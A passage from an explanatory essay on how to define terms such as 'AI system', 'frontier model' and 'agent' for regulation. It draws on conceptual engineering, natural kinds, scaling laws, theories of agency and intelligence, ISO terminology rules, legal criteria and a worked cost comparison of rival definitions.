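Schuett's approach also has to change for very general systems, which have no particular application. For these, he would rely more on capabilities, such as the ability to improve themselves repeatedly. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes the related argument that the risks of AI agents depend on engineering decisions, such as which tools and data they can use.

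### Whether the new definition changes the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a general objection to this way of defining terms in response to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace everyday concepts with more exact ones. Strawson argued that if someone asks a question in ordinary words and we answer with a concept we have redesigned, we may have answered a different question. Haslanger also warns that revisionary projects, including her own, can answer questions nobody asked.

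She replies that everyday concepts are vague and people use them differently, so we can adjust a concept a good deal before we change the subject. She thinks we can keep the old word if it still serves its central function, for instance by helping to explain the same core cases, and if the aims and effects of the change are acceptable. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) argue in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* that what counts as staying on topic depends on the context. The philosopher Steffen Koch calls the worry a red herring. He thinks the real difficulties are identifying good concepts and getting people to change the ones they have.

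Koch's position is attractive for statutes, where a definition is binding even if it changes the topic. But changing the topic can still do harm when people use evidence gathered under one definition to draw conclusions under another. If a city starts to count spreadsheets as AI, its next survey will show a sudden jump in city agencies' use of AI, and a study of harms from machine learning will no longer apply to most of the tools the rule covers. The new definition may be better for inspecting tools, but the city needs to disclose the change before anyone compares the figures.

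### Persuasive definitions

A redefinition can also hide a policy choice in a word. In 1938, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described this as "persuasive definition", in which someone changes what a familiar, emotionally charged word describes but keeps the charge, in order to redirect people's attitudes. In his example, one person says that a friend lacks culture because he has little education and makes few literary references. Another replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than most educated people. The second speaker has changed what "culture" describes so that the friend gets the praise the word carries.

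In AI policy, "safety" is a word of this kind. Almost nobody opposes safety, so whoever decides what counts as AI safety work gains some authority from the word. The term "AI" can attract investment or cause alarm, and a law that classifies a spreadsheet as AI can make the spreadsheet sound more dangerous than it is.

People who defend a term's old meaning may be persuading too, so simply banning persuasive definitions would be difficult. ICAR's *Definition (4)*, an entry on argumentation from a French linguistics laboratory, points out that Stevenson treats only the second speaker as a persuader. The first speaker's definition also selects from a vague concept, and he uses it to exclude the friend. Someone who says that a spreadsheet "isn't really AI" may be doing the same thing.

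Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, rejects a rule that would allow redefinition only in borderline cases, because an advocate with a new theory can create the borderline cases and then claim the right to settle them. On his view, a persuasive definition is legitimate if the speaker makes clear which theory it comes from and justifies it to people who don't share that theory. If a further argument depends on the definition, the speaker must also explain why the new meaning should use the old word instead of a new one.

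One way to check an argument for a legal duty is to replace the charged word with a neutral label, such as "class B systems", and see whether the argument still works. The argument for auditing police facial recognition still works, because it is based on the harm of misidentifying people. An argument for auditing a spreadsheet only because it counts as AI would fail.

It also helps to ask who benefits from a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It recommends that whoever writes the definition be independent of the outcome, and it rejects definitions that someone claiming to have built such a system can satisfy on a few tasks they chose themselves. Independence doesn't guarantee a good definition, and a company with a financial interest could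 still write one, but readers have reason to examine the company's definition more closely.

### When people disagree about the purpose

Choosing a concept by its purpose requires first settling on a purpose. Jenkins notes that groups with different aims could run an ameliorative inquiry into the same concept and reach different results. Laws usually have several aims. The EU AI Act, for example, is meant to encourage the use of trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. Someone who cares most about innovation has reason to define "AI system" more narrowly than someone who cares most about rights.

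*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses ameliorative analysis to compare three competing accounts of the field. The broadest includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. A narrower account is limited to work on catastrophes caused by future systems, and another to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the concept should serve two purposes, explaining what unites the field's central research programmes and helping to reduce harm from AI. They conclude that the broad account serves both better. The catastrophe account arbitrarily excludes much ordinary technical work on existing systems, and the engineering account excludes philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to harm people. They add that either restriction would lead funders and policymakers to neglect useful research and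 experts.

But someone who thinks the field exists to prevent catastrophe would reject the second purpose as Harding and Kirk-Giannini state it. If the purpose is to reduce all harms from AI, the definition that serves it best will naturally include all research aimed at reducing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly answer this by arguing that the broad account would help against catastrophes too. They argue that a language model's training text causes it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, and that researchers can test their methods more easily on systems that exist. Evidence could support or undermine these claims. Their opponents could reply that a broad field might spend most of its money on milder and more visible harms. The broad definition allows funders to judge each project on its merits but doesn't require them to.

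Haslanger argues that people in such disputes who are talking at cross-purposes have to state their broader goals before they can make progress. Stating these goals is useful even when it doesn't produce agreement. Some of the disagreement may turn out to be about facts, as it does here, and people with different goals may still want to cover the same systems. They can also use more than one concept, which Chalmers favours. He points out that a biological concept of woman could remain useful in medicine even if another concept serves justice better. Similarly, a law can define one class of systems for a duty to inform the public and a smaller class for a duty to pay for audits. But if the parties want incompatible things from the same duty, stating their goals won't settle whose purpose should prevail.

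### A new term or an old one

After deciding what a category should cover, drafters still have to name it. Chalmers thinks the choice of name matters little in theory but a great deal in practice. New words are hard to spread, while old ones already have associations and social roles. For example, extending "marriage" to same-sex couples achieves much more than giving them "civil unions", a new term that would lack the standing and many of the legal consequences of "marriage". But reusing a word causes confusion, because people also keep using it in the old sense.

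Chalmers considers getting other people to adopt a concept the hardest part of conceptual engineering. Legislators have an easier time than philosophers because a statutory definition binds everyone the statute applies to from the day it takes effect. Redefining an old word is therefore useful mainly for extending the word's existing legal consequences to new cases, as with the redefinition of marriage and the extension of the US stolen-vehicle law to aircraft.

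A new term is better when the old word has associations irrelevant to the rule, or when people still need the old meaning for something else. New York's "automated employment decision tool" is clumsy, but employers who see it know they have to look it up, whereas they may think they already know what "AI system" means.

The clumsy term is less helpful to a job applicant, who will probably search for "AI" if she wants to know her rights. A legislator can put "artificial intelligence" in the law's title, where she will find it, and attach the duties to the more exact term. Schuett similarly suggested that the Commission state in the preamble that the law's scope did not depend on the word "AI".

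## Defining a term by a scientific theory

Someone can defend a definition by arguing that the term means whatever plays a certain part in the best theory of the subject. For example, people recognised gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before chemists found that it is the element with atomic number 79. Iron pyrite can look like gold, but a jeweller who takes it for gold is mistaken, even if he and his customers all call it gold.

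Defining a term by a scientific theory appeals to regulators because the resulting category supports predictions. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one sample of gold can expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature. If "frontier model" named a category like that, officials could test a few frontier models and know what to expect from the rest. The category would also be harder to manipulate, because neither companies nor legislators would decide what belongs to it.

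### Natural kinds

Philosophers call such a category a natural kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc is a standard example. "Cars manufactured in Germany" is not a natural kind, though the grouping isn't arbitrary.

Saul Kripke argued that terms for natural kinds refer to a thing's underlying nature, not to the features we recognise it by. If explorers found animals that looked exactly like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, we would deny they were tigers. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. He held that this liquid isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when nobody knew the chemistry.

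These arguments assume that two samples are the same substance only if they have the same chemical structure. The philosopher Nathan Salmon pointed out that the arguments depend mainly on this assumption, and that it doesn't follow from a theory of meaning. The assumption is plausible for water, but nobody has established what the equivalent of chemical structure would be for AI agents.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits less tidy subjects. His main example was biological species, which he described as clusters of properties kept together by mechanisms such as interbreeding. No single property has to be present, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The category supports predictions even though its edges are vague.

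If "AI agent" is a natural kind at all, it is probably the kind Boyd described. Planning, memory and tool use often occur together because a developer who builds in one has a reason to add the others. But this cluster depends on engineering decisions that could change within a year, whereas the mechanisms that hold a species together usually last many generations.

### Lewis's method

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) uses a detective story to illustrate a general method for defining terms by their roles in a theory. A detective tells a group of guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they understand them because each name stands for whoever has that role in the story. If the guests then learn that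 the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The same method works for a scientific theory:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t], in which t is the new term and people already understand all the other words.
2. Replace the new term with a variable. The result, T[x], describes a role that something might fill.
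3. Define t as the one thing that fills the role.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis also argued that a term names nothing if nothing comes close to filling its role, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. He concluded the same about a term whose role is filled by several things. But a term can still name something when the theory is slightly wrong. If the detective gets the time of Y's visit to the attic wrong, "Y" still names the person who comes nearest to fitting the story, provided that nobody else comes equally near.

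Suppose the theory behind "frontier model" is that training with the most compute gives some models the greatest general ability, and that they therefore acquire dangerous abilities first. If one group of models fitted this whole description, Lewis's method would pick it out. But a small model trained on biological data could have a dangerous ability without much compute or general ability. The models trained with the most compute would then fit one part of the theory and the most dangerous models another, and it may be unclear which group fits the theory better.

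To get an answer, someone would have to decide which part of the theory matters most. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to settle which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. Legislators, unlike scientists, can settle this by choosing the part that their rule is about. A rule meant to prevent biological attacks should be based on the dangerous ability. But then the rule's purpose determines what the term means, and the theory only helps to find the things that fit.

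### What scaling laws support

The theory most relevant to "frontier model" consists of scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A widely used one comes from a team at DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text were, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants.

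For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.094, or about 1.86. With ten times the compute, split equally between more parameters and more text, the loss falls to about 1.81, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 15.6% to 16.4%.

This regularity is good evidence that compute is a better proxy than size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, used roughly the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99), and Chinchilla did better on most tests of ability. A law that defined frontier models as those with more than 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla.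 The two models also show that compute predicts loss reliably only when developers divide it sensibly between parameters and training text.

The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that loss changes fairly smoothly with compute, but performance on real tasks changes much less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test. Scores rose well above chance only in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

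Some researchers think that such leaps come from the way people score the tests, and that the underlying ability grows gradually. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3% to 59%. These researchers may be right, but the leaps still matter to a regulator, because many dangerous tasks also require every step to work. An attack on a computer network may achieve nothing if one of its five steps fails.

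Neither side of this dispute provides a natural boundary for "frontier model". Chlorine and argon are distinct kinds because no atom has between 17 and 18 protons. The loss curve has no such gap between models trained with 10^25 FLOP and those trained with 10^26. If abilities do appear in leaps, they appear at different amounts of compute for different tasks and models, so there are many possible boundaries instead of one.

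The formula is even less informative about harm, which also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets can defend themselves. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination. Scaling laws support that use fairly well, but they don't establish that every model above the threshold is dangerous or that every model below it is safe.

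### A thermostat and three theories of agency

There are more theories of what an "agent" is than of what a "frontier model" is. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, list seven existing accounts before adding their own. A thermostat is a useful test case because its mechanism is well understood. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that turns on the heater.

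In their textbook, Russell and Norvig call something an agent if we can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat is an agent because it senses the temperature and switches on the heater. They acknowledge that we could view even a pocket calculator as an agent, though this would hardly help us understand it. They intend the definition as a framework for designing programs, which can be useful even if it excludes very little, but a legal duty on agents in this sense would apply to every thermostat manufacturer.

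The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead how we predict what a thing will do. We take the "intentional stance" when we treat the thing as having beliefs and goals and expect it to do what serves those goals. People play against a chess computer this way, since nobody could predict its moves by following the electricity through its circuits. We can treat the thermostat the same way, saying it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. But we can predict its behaviour just as well from the bending strip, so the stance gains us almost nothing.

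Dennett put the thermostat at the bottom of a continuous scale and thought there was no particular point on it where a device starts to have real beliefs. This seems reasonable as philosophy, but a law would still have to specify how useful the intentional stance must be before a duty applies.

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it goes right, and 30% if it goes left. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to learn this, the mouse starts to go left, which shows that it was going right to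 get the cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat still switches the unit on when the room gets cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

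They reach the same result for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) no longer adapts, so the agent is the training process that would have produced a different policy. This is awkward for a law, which usually regulates the product a company sells.

The result may differ for current agents built on language models. Such an agent can often change its plan during a task if it reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, so it would meet the condition even though its parameters are fixed. An official could test for this by changing what an action does, letting the system find out, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

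The formal method determines whether a system contains an agent by using a causal model of the whole system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can give different answers for essentially the same causal model. The method separates ordinary variables, such as where a mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, but doesn't define what makes something a mechanism. It finds an agent when a researcher includes the mechanism variables in the model, but not when she leaves them out. A company could exploit this kind of freedom by choosing the model that contains no agent. The paper also describes the method as theoretical and not usable in practice.

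### An exact definition that nobody can compute

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered an even more exact definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent perceives and acts, as Russell and Norvig's does, and it also receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. The formal measure is:

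Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under these weights, Deep Blue scores very low despite being superb at chess, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions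 have led to reward would score higher, because it does slightly better than chance in a huge number of simple environments.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes a practical test difficult to build. K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But even ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two systems.

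Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six ways of defining intelligence. He groups Legg and Hutter's informal definition with others based on adapting to an environment. He argues that these definitions are too broad, because bacteria adapt to their surroundings and some viruses can infect several species. He also argues that they neglect planning and can't be tested fully, since nobody can list every environment.

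His point about testing is correct, and it also applies to the formula. His other objections are weaker against the formula, because every system gets a score and a bacterium can therefore have a tiny amount of intelligence. Planning also counts toward the score, because V includes future rewards. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where an agent that gives up a small reward to climb to the top gets a larger one on the way down.

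A law that applied to every system scoring above some level would be exact, but no company could find out whether it had to comply. Officials would have to replace the score with a limited set of tests, and the choice of tests would determine what the law covered.

### Objections from science and from law

A definition that relies on a theory can fail when the theory does. Chemists once treated "phlogisticated air" as a kind of gas, and biologists no longer think that reptiles form a natural kind. Theories of AI change faster. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws and recommended that developers use most of any extra compute to train larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in about equal proportion. A statute based on the 2020 recommendation would have needed amending within about two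 years.

Experts also disagree at any given time. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to weight the environments in their formula. Chen cites a 2018 survey that asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions of intelligence. Only 56% of respondents agreed with the most popular one, by the AI researcher Pei Wang. If a statute deferred to "the scientific definition" of intelligence, a court would have to decide which scientists' definition to use.

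Even a settled theory may divide things in the wrong way for a law. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under an 1883 tariff law that taxed imported vegetables but let fruit in free. The Court accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit but ruled that it was taxable as a vegetable, because people ordinarily call tomatoes vegetables and eat them with dinner rather than as dessert.

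The botanists were right, but their category groups plants by how they reproduce, which was irrelevant to the tariff. The case doesn't show that courts always prefer ordinary speech to science, because the tariff law didn't define "vegetables" and witnesses from the produce trade said the word had no special meaning there. The argument for a technical definition is also stronger for a new term such as "frontier model" than it was for "vegetables", because the new term has no settled everyday meaning.

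### Expert bodies and technical standards

Defenders of scientific definitions can answer much of this by keeping the theory out of the statute. The statute would state what the category is for, and an expert body would say which measurements currently identify its members. Units of length already work this way. From 1889 the standard metre was the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. The international conference responsible for the unit redefined it by the wavelength of light from krypton in 1960, and by the speed of light in 1983. Countries didn't have to rewrite their building codes, because each new metre matched the previous one as closely as anyone could measure.

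A law on AI could similarly cover models that give substantial help with a biological attack, and refer to a published standard for the tests that identify them. If the science improved, the expert body would revise the standard, and companies would still have notice because they could look up the version in force. Standards would also help with simpler matters, such as measuring training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for this, so two developers could report different totals for the same work.

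The metre was an unusually easy case because everyone already agreed on roughly how long it was. Astronomers faced a harder one in 2006, when they voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They knew Pluto's size and orbit well but still disagreed, because they had to choose which features of a planet mattered most. AI experts would often face the same kind of choice, and many of them work for the companies the definition would cover. They could estimate how many dangerous models a given test would miss, but they would have no special authority on how many missed models the public should accept.

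## Tests for comparing rival definitions

Usage, purpose and theory can each support more than one definition of the same term, so choosing between rivals requires a way to compare them. Philosophers, lawyers and standards bodies have listed what a good definition should achieve. Their lists overlap, but they address definitions for different kinds of work, and some of their advice conflicts.

### Carnap's four criteria

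Carnap set out his criteria in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he was trying to replace the vague everyday idea of probability with something exact. He called this kind of replacement "explication" and gave four requirements for the new concept:

1. It is similar to the old concept, so people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are acceptable.
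2. It is exact, with explicit rules for its use that connect it to other scientific concepts.
3. It is fruitful, which means that it helps to state many general laws or theorems.
4. It is as simple as the other requirements allow.

One of his examples was fish. As Chen retells it, the everyday word roughly covered animals that live in the sea, including whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept departs from the everyday one, but zoologists can say much more that is true of everything it covers.

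Carnap thought we can ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another, but that it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. He also noticed that scholars who attacked each other's definitions of probability were often defining different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. So before comparing two definitions, it helps to check that they are meant to define the same thing.

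Fruitfulness is hard to apply to law because a legal definition has to be useful for the rule that contains it. A tax code's definition of "dependant" can be good without helping anyone state a scientific law.

### Requirements for a legal definition

Schuett drew up a list of requirements for legal definitions, intended for legislators, because he thought legal scholars usually took such requirements for granted and rarely explained their legal basis. He then judged a dozen existing definitions of AI against the list, including ones by computer scientists, lawyers and governments.

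| Requirement | Legal origin | Do existing AI definitions meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | No |
| Precise | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine | No |
| Understandable | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicable | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Yes |

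A test's origin affects what happens when a definition fails it. Proportionality, for example, is in the EU's founding treaties, which forbid the Union to do more than its objectives require. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that a criminal statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The statute had punished state contractors who paid less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Courts won't usually strike down a definition for being impracticable, though such a definition wastes time and money.

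Schuett finds definitions of AI imprecise partly because some explain "intelligence" with another unclear word, such as "goal". He also criticises the idea of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the best expected result. No system always does this, so a court would need to know how often a system must do it to qualify. His example of an impracticable definition is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A court couldn't run this test for every disputed product, and it would exclude a self-driving car that doesn't converse.

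Schuett rates the definitions of AI more favorably on flexibility, because some are decades old and still apply to current systems. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained that once something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Schuett responds that this is a change in how people talk, which may not affect a written definition.

These verdicts are weak as a comparison because they apply to the dozen definitions as a group. The definitions that cover harmless game-playing programs do not always leave out a faulty self-driving car. Schuett also calls his evaluation "necessarily subjective" and doesn't weight the requirements.

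His list doesn't weight its requirements, which matters when he applies it to the definitions he prefers, those by technique, application and capability. Existing definitions of AI meet one requirement, definitions by technique meet three, and definitions by application or capability meet four. But all of them are under-inclusive, and only definitions by application avoid being over-inclusive. The definitions he prefers score higher mainly because people can understand and apply them more easily, and the tally doesn't show whether that is worth the dangerous systems they miss.

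Sun and colleagues sort their criteria into three groups:

- **Structural clarity.** The definition states necessary and sufficient conditions in plain language, and a non-specialist can apply it from the text alone. It fixes the outer boundary and leaves finer distinctions to secondary rules.
- **Technical coherence.** It describes what a system does instead of how it works, and officials can update it through standards, guidance or reviews.
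- **Legal operability.** Officials can observe each element or find it in documents. The definition covers only what the law is meant to govern, and its vocabulary is compatible with that of engineers and other countries.

Their own operational definition of an AI model, as trained parameters plus architecture, does badly on one of these criteria because it describes how a model is built. But it is easy to verify, since an engineer can point to a file of parameters. Under their conceptual definition, people could argue for a long time over which part of a system does its reasoning.

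### Rules for technical terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for writing definitions, ISO 704, which applies to legal and administrative terms as well as technical ones. In the current edition, *Terminology work* (2022), ISO prefers definitions that name a broader category and then the features that set the concept apart. An optical mouse, for example, is a computer mouse that detects movement with light sensors.

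The previous edition, ISO's *Terminology work* (2009), illustrates three kinds of faulty definition. An inaccurate definition is too broad or too narrow. A negative one describes what something is not, as when someone defines a deciduous tree as a "tree other than an evergreen tree". A circular one leads back to the term it should explain, as when someone defines a virgin forest as a natural stand of trees, and a natural stand of trees as one that grew in a virgin forest.

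An older edition of ISO's *Terminology work* (2000) explains a useful check called substitution, in which the drafter replaces the term with its definition and sees whether the text still means the same thing. Suppose a law requires developers to run a safety test on every "high-risk model" before release, and defines a high-risk model as one that has failed a safety test. After substitution, the law requires developers to test only models that have already failed a test, so nobody has to run the first one.

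The EU's definition of "AI system" has the form that ISO prefers, since it starts with "machine-based system" and adds distinguishing features. But it also mentions adaptation after deployment, which is optional and so doesn't help distinguish AI systems from other machine-based systems. ISO would put such information in a note.

The 2000 edition of ISO 704 allows a definition that merely lists its instances if the list is short and complete and readers can find out what each item means. Its example is "threatened species", which covers critically endangered, endangered and vulnerable species. The current edition still has a section on writing such definitions. Sun and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the rule when they report that such definitions are inadequate under ISO 704. Legislators who list high-risk applications are not breaking a basic rule of terminology, although their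 lists may be incomplete.

### Where the lists differ

| | Carnap | Schuett | Sun and colleagues | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing usage | Similar in most cases | Natural language where possible | Compatible with technical and international vocabulary | Consistent with definitions of related concepts |
| Exactness | Explicit rules for use | Clear answer in each case | Necessary and sufficient conditions | No circularity |
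| Coverage | No separate criterion | Fits the regulation's objective | Fits what the law is meant to govern | Fits the concept |
| Ease of use | Simple | Understandable and practicable | Usable by non-specialists | Concise |
| Change | No separate criterion | Flexible | Technology-neutral and easy to update | No separate criterion |

All four lists include exactness, but they differ over coverage. For ISO, a definition of "optical mouse" is too broad if it also covers mice that use rollers, because those belong to a different concept. For Schuett, the right coverage depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to prevent electric shocks should probably cover both kinds of mouse, so a definition that ISO would accept would be too narrow.

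The 2009 edition of ISO 704 classifies operational definitions as explanations rather than proper definitions, whereas Sun and colleagues think regulators can't do without them. ISO's definitions are meant to help people understand each other when they use a term, while an official has to decide whether a particular company owes a duty. The 2000 edition recognizes this difference, noting that definitions in laws tend to be "interpretive rather than defining". ISO's rules are good for finding faults in drafting, but they can't show whether a well-drafted definition covers the right systems.

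The criteria can conflict even within one list. Schuett notes that a broad definition of a technique will probably last longer but will be less precise. Weitzel suggests vague wording for a new field, because agencies can adapt it as they learn, and detailed wording for a settled one.

### Counterexamples

The simplest way to apply these criteria is to collect cases in which the right answer is fairly clear and check how each definition classifies them. The collection should include harmless systems a definition might cover by accident and dangerous ones it might miss. It is best to choose the cases before studying the definitions, since someone who already has a favourite will tend to think of cases that suit it.

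How much a counterexample matters depends on the whole rule, because a broad definition may do little harm if the duties apply to something narrower. Weitzel finds, for example, that the EU AI Act's definition of "AI system" covers Minecraft. But most of the Act's duties apply to narrower categories, such as high-risk systems, so the game's publisher probably has very few. The counterexample would be much more serious if the Act required an independent audit of every AI system.

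A single counterexample also can't show how common or how serious an error is. Almost every usable definition has some counterexamples, so comparing rivals usually means counting the cases each one gets wrong.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and legislators want to impose a safety duty on those 10. Definition A covers models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which includes 8 of the dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. Definition B covers models that do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, which includes 9 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones. Applying A costs nothing, but applying B requires testing all 100 models at a cost of 1 unit each. Under either definition, each harmless model covered costs 1 unit and each dangerous model missed costs m units.

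| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Cost of testing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (compute) | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2m + 20 |
| B (capability tests) | 1 | 5 | 100 | m + 105 |

Definition A costs less than B when 2m + 20 is smaller than m + 105, or when m is below 85. Above 85, B costs less. B makes fewer errors of both kinds, but its tests cost 100 units and save only 15 in wrong inclusions. The choice therefore depends on whether catching one more dangerous model is worth a net cost of 85 units.

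Whether a definition should err towards covering too much or too little depends on the subject. Weitzel thinks a rule on autonomous weapons should err towards covering too much, because missing a weapon could be disastrous. He would let a telemarketing rule err towards covering too little, because a few more unwanted calls are better than compliance costs for every mobile app developer.

Simply counting correct classifications would hide this. A classifies 78 models correctly and B classifies 94, but a definition that covered nothing would classify 90 correctly, more than A, while missing every dangerous model.

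The comparison should also include a definition that covers every model. It wrongly covers 90 models and misses none, so it costs 90 units, which is less than B for any value of m. This happens because a wrong inclusion in the example costs no more than a test, whereas a real safety duty would often cost far more than the test that triggers it. If each wrong inclusion costs 5 units, the totals are 2m + 100 for A, m + 125 for B and 450 for covering every model. B then has the lowest total when m is between 25 and 325.

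### Who decides which models are dangerous

The example assumes that 10 models are dangerous. Real legislators would need a way to judge which models are dangerous that didn't depend on either definition. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a quick test for a disease. They compare it with a slower, more reliable diagnosis, and if the quick test's results influence that diagnosis, the test looks better than it is. Similarly, if legislators use the capability tests in B to decide which models count as dangerous, B will appear to make no errors.

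Experts could instead study a sample of models in depth without knowing which definition covers each one. Records of harm would also help, but a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that a model is safe. A dangerous model may have caused no harm because few people have used it or because its safeguards have worked so far.

Experts may also disagree about which models are dangerous, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with each group's list. Suppose a second group considers the 5 supposedly harmless models covered by B to be dangerous, and A covers none of them. Of the 15 models now counted as dangerous, A misses 7 and B misses 1, so the totals become 7m + 20 for A and m + 100 for B. A now has the lower total only if m is below about 13. This disagreement over 5 models has changed the result more than many disagreements over the value of m would.

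### Agreement, notice and cost

If a definition is precise, people who apply it separately should get the same answers. In the invented example, two laboratories might each apply B and cover 14 models, but have only 10 of those in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 models, counting the 82 that neither covers. This sounds impressive, but they would agree on about 76 by chance, because each puts most models outside the definition. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

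κ = (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.67

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The 8 disputed models are also useful, because the laboratories can work out which words or measurements led them to different answers. If Sun and colleagues are right that non-specialists should be able to apply a legal definition, the trial should include some. Agreement doesn't show that a definition is good, because officials could also agree perfectly on one that uses an irrelevant criterion, such as the first letter of a model's name.

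A drafter can also compare when the information for each part of the definition becomes available with when the duty starts. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. B could therefore trigger a duty that applies at release, but developers couldn't use it to find out beforehand whether they must protect the model from theft during training. If companies can't find out what the law requires in time to comply, the rule may fail the requirement of legal certainty, even if the definition's total cost is low.

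The cost of applying a definition includes the cost of finding out what it means. Weitzel points out that the EU's category of high-risk systems includes some marine equipment, which another EU law defines by reference to international maritime conventions. A large company can pay a lawyer to check these rules, but a start-up with a face-swapping app may not be able to. The same total cost can also fall on different people. If developers pay for the tests in B, they pay to test 86 models that turn out not to be covered.

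### Goodhart's law

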